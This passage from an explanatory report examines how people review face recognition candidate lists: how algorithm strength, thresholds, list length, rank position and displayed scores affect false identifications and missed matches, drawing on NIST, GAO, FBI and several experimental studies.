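| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% |
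| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% |

The rise from the middle band to the strictest is much steeper than the rise before it. Volunteers still caught 79% of the wrong pairs in the strictest band, so even untrained review was useful.

Acceptance rates reflect caution as well as skill. Researchers therefore use a measure called sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", which combines the rate of correct acceptances with the rate of wrong ones:

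*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of same-person pairs that people accept, *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they accept, and *z* is the same bell-curve conversion as in the passport calculations. A *d′* of zero means that people accept strangers as often as true matches, so they can't tell the two apart. A higher *d′* means they are better at telling them apart. Becoming more cautious does not raise the score if that ability stays the same.

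Volunteers accepted 67% of the same-person pairs (*z* ≈ 0.44). In the least strict band, *F* is 8.5% (*z* ≈ −1.37), so *d′* is 1.81. It fell to 1.70 in the middle band and 1.24 in the strictest. The pairs in the strictest band were harder than those in the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose designers used an algorithm and human judges to find difficult pairs. People score a *d′* between about 1.64 and 1.75 on that test.

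Edakoth and colleagues also report that volunteers became less inclined to answer "different people" in the strictest band. This is probably weak evidence about their attitude, because the volunteers did not know which band a pair came from and the rate of correct acceptances was 67% in all three bands. When *H* stays fixed and *F* rises, the calculated bias must change too.

In the strictest band, volunteers accepted algorithm C's wrong pairs almost twice as often as algorithm A's, although the two products have similar accuracy on technical tests. But each figure in the table comes from only three pairs of faces, which is too few to represent all of a product's mistakes. The acceptance rates for those particular pairs are fairly precise, because around 200 people judged each set. The comparison between bands is more reliable because the same trend appears in all four products, though the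 strictest band had only nine different pairs, since some appeared in more than one set.

### From pairs to candidate lists

The volunteers in this experiment judged pairs of faces and never chose from a list, but the bands suggest what kind of faces a list would contain. In a gallery of a million people, about ten strangers should score above the one-in-100,000 mark, and one of them above the one-in-a-million mark. The eight highest-scoring strangers would therefore come almost entirely from the strictest band, with perhaps one closer still.

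As with the 1999 arrays, predicting list errors from the error rate on single pairs gives more errors than people made. If people judged eight candidates independently, with a 21% chance of error on each, they would wrongly accept at least one face on 85% of match-absent lists. Untrained people in the passport experiment did so on an estimated 56%, though the 21% figure came from different photographs, algorithms and participants.

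Ordinary reviews would also be harder than the experiment suggests for other reasons. The photographs were clear and the faces looked straight at the camera. The reference set was too small to produce many strangers who scored above the one-in-a-million mark, and Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse with those. A national police gallery would produce them in almost every search. On the other hand, the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so the average pair in a band should be somewhat easier.

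### When a better algorithm still helps

A better algorithm makes the candidate list harder to judge, but its benefits can outweigh that drawback. The harder list alone is therefore not a reason for agencies to keep their old software. The benefits depend on whether the person is in the gallery and whether the agency uses a threshold.

When the person being searched for was in the gallery, the older algorithm in the passport study put the true match among its top eight in about 90% of searches in a NIST benchmark. The best algorithms that Grother and colleagues tested in 2018 ranked it first in more than 99.8% of searches of 12 million people with all their past photographs enrolled. In the passport experiment, untrained reviewers picked out the true match from an estimated 51% of the lists that contained it.

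With the old algorithm, 900 lists contain the true match, and reviewers find it in about 459 of them, or 51%. With the new one, about 998 lists contain it, so reviewers' success rate could fall to about 46% before they found fewer people than with the old one. The new algorithm also eliminates nearly all of the 100 lists that lacked the true match, along with the false alarms they led to.

Once the true match is on almost every list, better algorithms can add very little to this gain, but the lookalikes may go on getting closer. Algorithms are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition to governments, reported errors more than 40% lower than those of its 2025 algorithm in NIST's test of visa and border photographs. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, reported that a newcomer, TrueSight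 Laboratories, had risen sharply in NIST's rankings. But if an agency already has a good algorithm and clear photographs, an even better algorithm will put few additional true matches in front of its reviewers.

When the person being searched for is not in the gallery, the old and new algorithms both fill the fixed-length list with eight strangers. If the new algorithm's strangers are more convincing, reviewers will make more false alarms, and nothing else in the search will offset them.

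A threshold greatly changes the result. The figures from Edakoth and colleagues allow a rough estimate for one search of a million-person gallery that does not contain the person in the probe. The estimate assumes a reviewer judges each returned face separately, and it leaves out the one stranger who would score above the one-in-a-million mark.

| Threshold's false match rate | Lookalikes returned | Expected wrong acceptances |
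|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 2 |

The proportions matter here more than the totals, since no agency would ask someone to review 1,000 faces. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts the number of lookalikes a hundredfold. Although the reviewer becomes about two and a half times as likely to accept each remaining lookalike, wrong acceptances still fall by a factor of more than 40. The remaining faces are harder to reject mainly because the strict threshold has removed the easy ones.

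With better algorithms, agencies can set strict thresholds and lose few true matches. All four products in this experiment rejected no more than 1% of genuine pairs at any of the settings. An agency that raised the threshold this far with an older product would have lost many more true matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Home Office's new algorithm, a strict threshold eliminated no true matches.

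Those results depend on clear photographs. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold using good-quality probes and kept it while they degraded the probes. At the worst quality, fewer than 2% of searches for people in the gallery produced a score above the threshold. Almost no strangers scored above it either, so a detective would have received an empty list nearly every time.

Investigators with blurred stills therefore commonly search without a threshold, and a better algorithm can then fill their lists with more convincing strangers.

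## How list length changes the errors

When a search has no threshold, someone has to decide how many faces the software returns. A longer list is more likely to contain the true match, because the software may have ranked it 15th or 40th. But a longer list also shows the reviewer more lookalikes, and the reviewer may accept one of them.

In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the FBI's national search system set the length of candidate lists. GAO's *FBI Face Recognition Technology* reports that police could ask for 2 to 50 candidates, and got 20 if they did not choose a number. Officials in Michigan always asked for 50. They said the longer list helped with poor probes, for which the true match was more likely to fall outside the top 10 or 20.

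In the FBI's test on 926,000 photographs, a list of 50 contained the true match in 86% of searches for people who were in the database. The FBI did not know the figure for any shorter list. It had originally set a 20% limit on false positives, but later decided the limit was irrelevant to a list of 50 and never tested whether the system met it. Officials argued that the list contains only leads, which a person still has to check. GAO replied that returning more faces generally raises the false positive rate along with the detection rate, so an agency needs to know both.

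The FBI's argument leaves the wrong faces to the reviewer, so it holds only if reviewers can cope as the list grows.

### The arithmetic of a longer list

In the simplest model, a reviewer judges each lookalike independently and accepts it with probability *p*, so the chance of accepting at least one of *n* lookalikes is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Lookalikes on the list | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
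|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | almost 100% |

Even a very careful reviewer, who wrongly accepts only one face in a hundred, would choose a stranger from about 10% of match-absent lists with 10 faces and from nearly two-thirds of those with 100.

When the person is in the gallery, a longer list has a benefit to set against this:

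share of people found = *D* × *H*

Here *D* is the share of searches whose list contains the true match, and *H* is the reviewers' hit rate on those lists. A longer list raises *D*, but if it also lowers *H*, the agency may find fewer people.

When the software often ranks the true match low, a longer list can help an agency find more people, even if reviewers miss more of the matches it contains. In an invented example with blurred stills, a list of 10 contains the true match in 60% of searches, and a list of 50 contains it in 75%. If reviewers pick out the match in half of the short lists that contain it, the agency finds 30% of the people it searches for. With the long lists, reviewers need to pick out the match in only 40% of the lists that contain it for the agency to find as many people.

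A longer list helps much less when the photographs are clear and the algorithm is good. In *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco*, Del Greco (2019) told Congress about the algorithm the FBI had picked to replace its old one after NIST's 2018 tests. It put the true match at rank one in 99.12% of searches and in the top 50 in 99.72%. Adding the other 49 faces therefore raises *D* by only 0.6 percentage points, and a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 59.6% would cancel that gain.

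In 1,000 searches for people in the gallery, six more lists would contain the true match. In 1,000 searches for people outside it, with *p* at 1%, the formula gives 10 false alarms for a list of one face and 395 for a list of 50. With *p* at 0.1%, false alarms still rise from 1 to 49.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula can greatly overestimate the errors on long lists. In 1999, people chose somebody from about 30% of match-absent arrays of ten, which corresponds to a *p* of 3.5%. With that *p*, the formula implies that people would choose somebody from 83% of match-absent lists of 50.

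*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer errors than that. The researchers gave 180 untrained people ten lists of 50 faces each, in a copy of SARI, the search system that Italian police use. Half of the lists included the right person, and participants found that person in 55% to 63% of them, depending on how many faces the screen showed at once. When the right person was absent, participants chose a lookalike from 28% to 41% of the lists, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.7% to 1.1%.

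The lists of 50 produced roughly as many false alarms as the arrays of ten. One reason may be that the lookalikes were easier to reject. The researchers made all ten lists from 500 pictures, some of them AI-generated, whereas SARI searches more than 10 million. The task was also different. Participants studied the face for five seconds before they saw the list, though they could bring it back beside any candidate.

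In a real search, faces further down the list also look less like the probe, and how much less depends on the size of the gallery. In a gallery of *N* people, about one stranger in *N*/*n* resembles the probe at least as closely as the *n*th lookalike.

| People in the gallery | 10th lookalike | 50th lookalike | 200th lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
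| 16.9 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 85,000 |

The last row is the number of people in the FBI's database in 2016, according to GAO. Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted strangers whose resemblance was between one in 100,000 and one in a million far more often than those between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. In a gallery of 10,000 people, most faces on a list of 50 are less convincing than even the easier group, while in the FBI's gallery even the 50th face belongs with the harder group. A constant *p* is therefore a poor assumption for a small gallery but a reasonable one for a national gallery and a clear probe.

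Reviewers may also set a higher standard when they have more faces to choose from. That would limit false alarms but also reduce hits. The next table shows what would happen if reviewers kept false alarms at 30% of match-absent lists, whatever their length.

| Faces on the list | Highest *p* that keeps false alarms at 30% | Chance of accepting the true match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 26% |
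| 100 | 0.4% | 19% |

The last column uses the sensitivity formula, rearranged as *z*(*H*) = *d′* + *z*(*p*), with a *d′* of 1.81, which Edakoth's volunteers scored on their easiest pairs. If reviewers became strict enough to hold false alarms steady as the list grew from 10 faces to 50, they would lose almost half of their hits.

The formula also assumes that reviewers look at every face. A reviewer who finds a convincing candidate at rank four has little reason to study the remaining 46, and a tired reviewer may stop at rank 20. Stopping early prevents false alarms among the faces the reviewer never reaches, but it also turns any true match among them into a miss, which defeats the purpose of a long list.

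Official rules differ on how many candidates a reviewer must examine. The FBI told GAO that agencies must analyse all the photographs they receive, and Naser and colleagues write that Italian operators decide only after going through all the candidates. The US Department of Justice advises agencies to review the "top candidate results" before they focus on one person.

Longer lists take more time to check in full. Students in the 2015 passport study spent about ten seconds on eight faces. At that pace, a list of 50 would take about a minute and a list of 200 more than four minutes. A passport officer who checks 60 lists a day looks at 480 faces if each list has eight, and 3,000 if each has 50.

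### Experiments with lists of up to 100 faces

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested the effect of list length directly in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*. Rebecca Heyer, who led biometrics research at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, had worked on the subject since her PhD. Her University of Adelaide staff page lists a 2011 conference paper on candidate list size.

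The first experiment tested inexperienced reviewers and the second tested experienced ones. Argueta and colleagues report that one of the experiments tested Australian government face examiners with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces.

In both experiments, reviewers made more false alarms and fewer hits with lists of 100. They also took longer to answer and felt less confident. Heyer and colleagues describe the effect of list length as large, though it varied with the operational context.

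The simple formula predicts the extra false alarms. The loss of hits is more worrying for an agency that wants long lists, because it means reviewers chose the true match less often when it appeared among 99 other photographs, even though it was on the list. One of the extra lookalikes may have resembled the probe more closely than the true match did, or reviewers who had seen dozens of near misses may have stopped trusting a correct choice and answered "nobody".

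If reviewers did raise their standard for the long lists, they did not raise it enough to stop false alarms from increasing. Hits also fell, so they did worse whether or not the list contained the person they were looking for, as novices did with the newer algorithm in the study by Clothier and colleagues.

Agencies often count on experience or training to help reviewers rule out the wrong faces. In December 2017, for example, the FBI's director approved a rule requiring police to complete training before they search the bureau's database, Del Greco said. Training may well reduce errors at every list length. But in the second experiment, Heyer's experienced reviewers still did worse with 100 faces, so an agency should not expect skilled staff to do as well with long lists as with short ones.

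These results show only how list length affects reviewers. Reviewers can have a lower hit rate with a longer list and still find more people if that list contains the true match much more often. Whether it does depends on the algorithm and the probe, and an experiment with reviewers cannot determine that.

### Quick recognition, then guessing

Heyer and colleagues also analysed response times. Reviewers reached their accurate answers quickly. When their search failed, they started guessing and made many errors.

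The bicycle thief example shows how this might happen with 50 custody photographs instead of eight. If the thief's photograph looks enough like the still, the analyst notices it on the first pass, checks it and answers. If no face stands out by the end of the list, the analyst could reasonably answer "nobody", but instead goes back to the few faces that seemed close and picks the best of them.

Such guesses are likely to be wrong. On a match-absent list, every face the analyst can go back to is the wrong person. On a match-present list, the analyst has already seen the true match without choosing it, and may well pass over it again. A list of 100 also offers more near misses to go back to than a list of 10, which would help explain why false alarms rise with list length.

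Naser and colleagues similarly found that participants who opened more side-by-side comparisons between the probe and a candidate tended to give fewer correct answers (a correlation of −0.18) and choose more lookalikes (0.22). Both correlations are weak, and the comparisons may not have caused the errors, since people who can't find a match probably open more comparisons.

Quick answers were more accurate, probably because the faces were easier to compare, so an agency can't expect better results from telling reviewers to hurry. Extra time can still help a facial examiner with a hard comparison.

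A slow response could still be a useful warning. A detective should doubt a face the reviewer chose after a long search of 100 candidates more than one the reviewer recognised almost at once. Speed may be a less reliable sign with a modern algorithm and a very large gallery, because a stranger who closely resembles the probe could stand out as quickly as the true match would.

### How long police lists are

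The passport experiments by White and colleagues used lists of eight faces, and those by Balsdon and colleagues used lists of four. Police systems often return far more. When Cardiff University evaluated face recognition at South Wales Police in 2018, the force's search system, AFR Identify, returned up to 200 results.

| System | Faces returned |
|---|---|
| FBI national system, 2016 and 2019 | 2 to 50, with 20 as the default |
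| Michigan's requests to the FBI system, 2016 | always 50 |
| SARI, used by Italian police, 2026 | always 50 |
| AFR Identify, South Wales Police, 2018 | up to 200 |

The Italian lists match the middle length in Heyer's experiments, and the FBI's default falls between the two shortest. The South Wales maximum was twice the longest Heyer tested. Michigan's system has produced even longer lists, including one of 243 faces in the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested.

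Small changes in list length add up across a national system. Del Greco told Congress that the FBI received 152,565 search requests from law enforcement agencies between the start of fiscal year 2017 and April 2019. If each request had returned the default of 20 faces, reviewers would have had about 3 million candidates to check, compared with about 7.6 million at 50 faces each. Nearly all of those faces would have been lookalikes, since most people have only a few photographs in the database.

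### Choosing a length

FBI officials told GAO that a valuable lead from an inaccurate system, even a rare one, was worth the effort of reviewing lists with no likely match. They were defending searches of other agencies' systems, but the same argument supports asking for more faces in each list. Many people would agree with it in a case of murder or a missing child.

The argument's weakness is that it covers only the reviewers' time. Someone who looks through photos of 50 strangers will sometimes pick one, and Heyer's results suggest that this happens more often as lists get longer. GAO also cites a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that police could bring in every innocent person on a list for questioning.

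A list of about ten faces should be long enough for a clear probe and a strong algorithm. A list of ten must contain the true match at least as often as a list of one. Based on the figures for the FBI's new algorithm, cutting the list from 50 faces to ten would therefore remove the true match in at most 0.6% of searches for people in the gallery. The reviewer would have 40 fewer faces to check.

With a blurred still, the true match may be far down the list, so a list of 50 can make sense if missing the person would be serious and the reviewer has time to look at every face. Both inexperienced and experienced reviewers did worse with lists of 100 or more. Lists that long are hard to defend without evidence that they include enough extra true matches to make up for the ones reviewers miss because of the length.

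Candidate lists should be shortest for passport and driving licence checks. Nearly every list in these checks contains no true match, so extra faces mostly add work and false alarms. Thresholds can prevent most of these lists, but with old software they also exclude many true matches. In an early NIST test on a population of 1.6 million, the share of true matches returned fell to 85% when the threshold let only one search in ten produce a false candidate.

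An agency could check its choice of list length by running its own probes through the software and counting how often the true match appears in the top 10, 20 or 50. GAO recommended that the FBI run accuracy tests of this kind on different list sizes. The agency would also have to test its reviewers at each length to learn how many of those matches they would find and how many strangers they would choose.

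## Rank position and the pull of the top-ranked face

Search software lists candidates in order of score, so a reviewer usually knows which one scored highest. Reviewers may choose that face because it is the most likely to be the person in the probe image, and using rank as evidence in this way can make their decisions more accurate. They may also choose it because they look at it first and longest, or because they trust the software more than their own judgment, which only gives one lookalike an advantage over the others.

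Researchers cannot separate these causes using ordinary casework, because the face at rank one is often the one that looks most like the probe. In the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants saw the photographs in random order and without ranks. They still chose the top-ranked lookalike from the largest gallery about 2.4 times as often as the average filler. The fillers came from ranks 21 to 25 of a search, so resemblance alone could explain that preference. A police force would therefore learn little about bias from finding that its reviewers mostly chose the face at rank one. To measure bias, researchers have to move faces up and down the list or change what reviewers believe about the order.

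### How often the true match comes first

With a good algorithm and a usable photograph, the true match is nearly always at rank one if it is in the gallery. According to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, an algorithm from the company Keyless put the right person first in 99.93% of searches where that person was in the gallery, in NIST's results of March 2025. The searches compared low-quality webcam pictures with 1.6 million police photographs, a category in which Keyless ranked only 11th. In the other seven searches per 10,000, a lower-ranked candidate could have been the right one.

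The National Physical Laboratory assumed in its 2025 test that police might ask for up to 200 candidates when they search a photograph after a crime. The true match ranked first in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery, so the other 199 candidates on a full list would have been lookalikes.

Some true matches appear below the top rank. With the algorithm that the FBI picked after NIST's 2018 tests, ranks 2 to 50 contained about two-thirds of the matches that were missing from rank one, but this was only six searches in 1,000.

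Looking past the first candidate helped less in one of NIST's tests of iris recognition, which searches for people by the pattern of the eye. With one eye per search and 500,000 people enrolled, the true match was not ranked first in 0.83% of searches. It was missing from the top ten in 0.71% of searches and from the top 100 in 0.59%, so most of the matches that were not first were not in the top 100 either.

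These figures change when photographs are poor, and police have many poor photographs. In 2019, NIST attributed most of the best algorithms' remaining errors to ageing, facial injuries and poor image quality.

Grother illustrated the limits with photographs of himself. He added a portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Pictures with his face in shadow, tilted, or turned 90 degrees from the camera all returned the portrait at rank one with a high score. He also showed three pictures that still caused trouble in 2026:

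- One returned the portrait at rank one, but with a weak score.
- Another returned it at rank 15, with a single algorithm.
- The last did not return it in the top 50.

A longer list would have helped with only one of those three pictures, and only with the right algorithm. All three are hand-picked photographs of one man, so they don't show how often each result occurs.

### When favouring rank one is justified

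A reviewer who knows that the person is in the gallery should strongly favor the face at rank one. With the FBI's chosen algorithm, the true match was at rank one about 165 times as often as at ranks 2 to 50 combined, so a reviewer who slightly prefers the face at rank seven is probably wrong. A reviewer who always picked the top face without looking at it would find 99% of the people in the gallery, whereas untrained people in the 2015 passport study found an estimated 51% of the true matches on their lists.

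In practice, the reviewer rarely knows that the person is in the gallery. Let *g* be the chance that the person is there, and *r* the chance that the search ranks the person first if so. Before the reviewer looks at any faces:

chance that the rank-one face is right = *g* × *r*

The reviewer then compares the face with the probe and forms an opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much that opinion should count:

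odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of that opinion if they are the same person ÷ chance of it if they are different people)

The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67% of same-person pairs as matches, along with 21% of the hardest pairs of strangers. At that level of skill, a reviewer's judgment of "same person" multiplies the odds that the two photos match by 0.67 ÷ 0.21, or about 3.2, and a judgment of "different people" multiplies them by 0.33 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.42.

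Suppose *r* is 99% and the person has an even chance of being in the gallery. The rank-one face then has a 49.5% chance of being right, or odds of 0.98 to 1. If the reviewer says "same person", the odds rise to about 3.1 to 1, or a 76% chance. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *g*.

| Chance that the person is in the gallery | Rank one is right, before looking | After the reviewer says "same person" | After the reviewer says "different people" |
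|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 96% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 29% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 0.25% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The top row might describe a theft by someone using a staff pass, when the gallery holds photographs of nearly everyone who has one. In that case, the search is better evidence than the reviewer's judgment. Even if the reviewer thinks the faces belong to different people, there is a 77% chance that they belong to the same person.

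The bottom row uses the reported rate of one fraudulent passport application in 400 and assumes that each fraudster already has a passport in another name. At that rate, more than 99 in 100 of the top-ranked faces that convince the reviewer would belong to someone other than the applicant.

Police searches can fall anywhere in between. Police in Scotland ran 4,006 searches in 2023–24, and Biometric Update reported that poor images had kept the match rate to about 2%. The share of searched people who were in the gallery was probably higher, because searches with poor images miss some of them. But a reviewer whose searches seldom produce a match has little reason to expect the right person at rank one.

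A blurred still also lowers *r*, the chance that the search ranks an enrolled person first. If *r* is 40% and the person has a 50% chance of being enrolled, the top-ranked face has a 20% chance of being right before review. A reviewer's judgment of "same person" would raise that to 44% if the reviewer were as accurate as the volunteers, but the real figure is probably lower because the volunteers judged clear photographs.

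### Why the habit fails when the person is absent

Every list has a face at rank one, whether or not the person being searched for is in the gallery. Ranking first is evidence of which candidate is the best match, but not of whether any candidate is the right person.

If a reviewer always chooses rank one in 1,000 searches and *r* is 99%, the number of errors depends on how many of the people searched for are in the gallery. If 900 are, the reviewer identifies 891 of them, picks the wrong person for nine, and makes 100 false alarms. If only 100 are, the same reviewer using the same software identifies 99, picks the wrong person for one, and makes 900 false alarms.

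Reviewers could easily learn from experience to favor the top-ranked face. The true matches they confirm are usually ranked first, so each success strengthens their trust in that position. They may never find out about the false alarms that should weaken that trust.

The top face on a match-absent list is also the hardest to reject, because the software rates it as the most similar face in the gallery. Argueta and colleagues suggest that in national databases, the top-ranked stranger may be almost guaranteed to be a double of the person in the probe. A reviewer who looks only at rank one avoids the other lookalikes but still sees the one most likely to be mistaken for that person.

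A candidate's similarity score can show how strong the match is, which the rank does not. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, no stranger scored above 3,051. On that scale, a score of 10,000 for the top candidate would be strong evidence of a match, even if the reviewer had doubted that the person was in the gallery. A score of 1,500 would be no evidence, though the candidate would appear in the same place on the screen.

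The wrong person can also get a high score. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and comparing one with the other gave scores typical of a true match. If only one twin were in a gallery, a search for the other would probably return the wrong twin at rank one with a convincing score. Grother puts the share of Americans who have an identical twin at 0.7%. He also showed, with a face of only 32 by 24 pixels, that very small images can produce high scores between strangers. So a poor probe can lower the true match's score, and it may also raise a stranger's.

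Habitually choosing the top-ranked face would affect some ethnic groups more than others. The National Physical Laboratory calculated which faces would rank first in searches for people outside the gallery if the probes had the same ethnic mix as the UK census. Asian and Black people made up about 14% of the probes but 31% of the top-ranked faces. Much of the difference arises because the test gallery held equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people. The percentages would change with the gallery's ethnic mix, so an agency would have to repeat the calculation with its own database.

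### Moving the match in fingerprint lists

The strongest direct test of rank's effect used fingerprints. An automated fingerprint identification system, or AFIS, works much like a face search. It compares a mark from a crime scene with a database of known prints and returns the most similar prints, ranked by similarity. An examiner then decides whether any of them came from the same finger as the mark.

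Dror and Wertheim (2011) reported an experiment with 23 fingerprint examiners in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, and published it with two colleagues as a journal article the next year. The examiners received 3,680 lists, 160 each, as part of their normal casework. The lists averaged 15 prints, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. In the lists that contained the matching print, the researchers put it first, last, or close to either end. They recorded what the examiners decided on all the lists.

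An examiner can wrongly exclude the matching print, deciding that it came from a different finger, or wrongly call the comparison inconclusive. Either error means missing a true match, as can happen with a face list. Examiners made these errors more often when the researchers had put the matching print far down the list.

Fingerprint examiners were more likely to match a mark to the wrong person's print when that print was near the top of the list. They made this error even when the correct print was further down the same list. The equivalent error on a face list would be choosing the wrong person's face.

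The missed matches are easier to interpret than the false identifications. A matching print is equally similar to the crime-scene mark wherever it appears on the list, so resemblance cannot explain why examiners overlooked it near the bottom. Dror and Wertheim describe moving only the matching print. If the other prints stayed in the software's order, those near the top were also the closest lookalikes, and some of the false identifications there may have come from real similarity.

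Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe the design differently. They say the researchers randomised the order of the search results, and examiners more often declared a match with whichever print came first, whether or not it was correct. If so, the false identifications are as clear a sign of bias as the missed matches.

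The examiners may have been paying more attention to the top prints or deferring to the software. Two findings fit the attention explanation, in which examiners study the first prints carefully and skim the rest. Stewart and Kukucka report that examiners spent longer on the print at the top of the list, and Dror and Wertheim link the effect of position especially to shorter comparison times.

Dror and Wertheim also found that the scores of the matching prints made no difference. Examiners who were deferring to the software should have been swayed by high scores, so this too is some evidence against deference. But the examiners might have ignored the scores and deferred to the ranking instead. They might also have spent longer on the first print because they expected it to match. Dror and Wertheim note that most successful AFIS searches put the matching print first, so this expectation would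 have been reasonable.

If examiners were told that the order was random and stopped favouring the top print, their trust in the ranking would have been the cause. If they still favoured it, they were probably just giving more attention to whatever came first.

In a face search, accepting the top-ranked face too readily would be a more serious error than overlooking low-ranked candidates. With a modern algorithm and a clear photograph, the true match is seldom below rank one, so an agency that overlooks low-ranked candidates misses few identifications. Accepting the top face too readily can produce a false alarm in any search for someone who is not in the gallery.

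With blurred stills, however, the true match may be at rank 30 or 40. If face reviewers behave like the fingerprint examiners, they will be most likely to overlook it there, and the longer list will help less than expected from the software's hit rates.

Reviewers of face lists may behave differently. Fingerprint examiners compare fine ridge details one print at a time, so their attention can easily fade over a list of 15. A face reviewer can glance at eight faces on one screen within a few seconds. The comparison with fingerprint examiners seems more apt for a list of 50 or 200 faces. Face reviewers also tend to have less training than fingerprint examiners, which might make them rely more on the ranking.

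### Random scores on three faces

Stewart and Kukucka, at Towson University in Maryland, tested whether a high score makes people favour a face. They recruited 156 US adults through a paid research website and asked them to act as facial examiners. They excluded seven who guessed the purpose of the study, leaving 149. The probe was a surveillance picture of a White man from a real criminal investigation, and the researchers told participants that he had committed an armed robbery.

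The three candidates were similar-looking men the researchers found through reverse image searches online. None of them was thought to be the robber, so every list was match-absent. Each candidate appeared next to the probe with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The researchers had made up these scores and assigned them to the faces at random. Participants had no time limit. They rated how similar each man looked to the robber from 1 to 7, then chose one of the three or "none of them".

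| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated the same face as looking more like the robber when it had a higher score beside it, and the differences were statistically significant.

The choices did not follow the scores. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, 38 picked the face with the highest score, 35 the middle one and 37 the lowest. Chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.938). Stewart and Kukucka report that the results did not support their prediction that people would most often choose the face with the highest score.

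The experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the position either. The first candidate always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, while the faces appeared in random order. The higher ratings could therefore come from the score, the position, or both. For example, people might rate the first face generously because they have not yet seen the others.

This overlap makes the result for choices more informative, because if being first and having the highest score both attracted people, the combined effect should have been easier to detect than either one alone, yet it did not appear. With 110 choices, though, the standard margin of error around 34.5% runs from about 26% to 43%. The experiment makes a very strong preference for the top face unlikely, at least under these conditions, but it could have missed a moderate one.

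Oddly, people rated one face as more similar but did not choose it more often. The top two scores differed by an average of only 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, which may have been too little to change many decisions. Participants may also have re-examined all three faces before choosing.

A second task in the same study shows that a design like this can detect bias in choices. Participants saw another robber and three more candidates, all Black men, each candidate with a line of personal information instead of a score. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. The study kept the faces in the same order and randomly assigned the information to them.

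Of the 84 people who chose somebody, 51.2% picked the man with similar crimes, 26.2% picked the prisoner and 22.6% picked the coastguard. Yet this information affected the ratings less than the scores did. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may sway people more than a number does. They also note that the two tasks showed men of different races to mostly White participants, who may have found the Black men's faces harder to compare and so relied more on the information.

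The candidates did not look much like the probes. Their average similarity ranged from 2.69 to 3.73 out of 7 in a pilot test, and a search of a large gallery would return closer lookalikes. Stewart and Kukucka think that longer lists and faces that are harder to tell apart would produce stronger bias, which is plausible because people tend to rely on outside information when they are unsure. They also kept the data of people who had paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors when asked what they had read about the candidates.

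Even so, 74% of participants in the task with scores chose one of the three strangers, a far higher false alarm rate than people showed with ten faces in 1999. The participants had heard that the software had found possible matches, so many may have expected the robber to be there. That expectation would increase wrong choices without directing them to the top face.

### Following a machine's verdict on a pair of faces

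Researchers have studied deference more often with single pairs of faces. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs already labelled on screen, for example as "same" or "different". Most labels were right, but some were wrong or marked the pair as unresolved. In all three experiments, people made more errors when the label was wrong.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020) notes that outside information can influence these judgements when people are uncertain, so hiding part of the face should strengthen that influence. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm's decision when the faces were masked, and became less accurate. They stayed just as confident, apparently without noticing how much they were relying on the algorithm. Hoods,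 caps and shadows often hide part of the face in police stills too.

How the software presents its result can also matter. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the true output of a system that made no errors on the test, in which one in ten pairs showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the system's similarity score or only its decision. But those who saw only the decision leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A rank may resemble a bare decision, since it also leaves out how strong the match is.

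However, people don't always follow the system's answers. Nobody in those experiments matched its perfect accuracy, although they could have done so by copying its answers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes earlier work in which people using a simulated system did worse than the system alone. They often overruled it when it was right and failed to notice when it was wrong. In the 2024 study, people who trusted automation more benefited more from the system's help.

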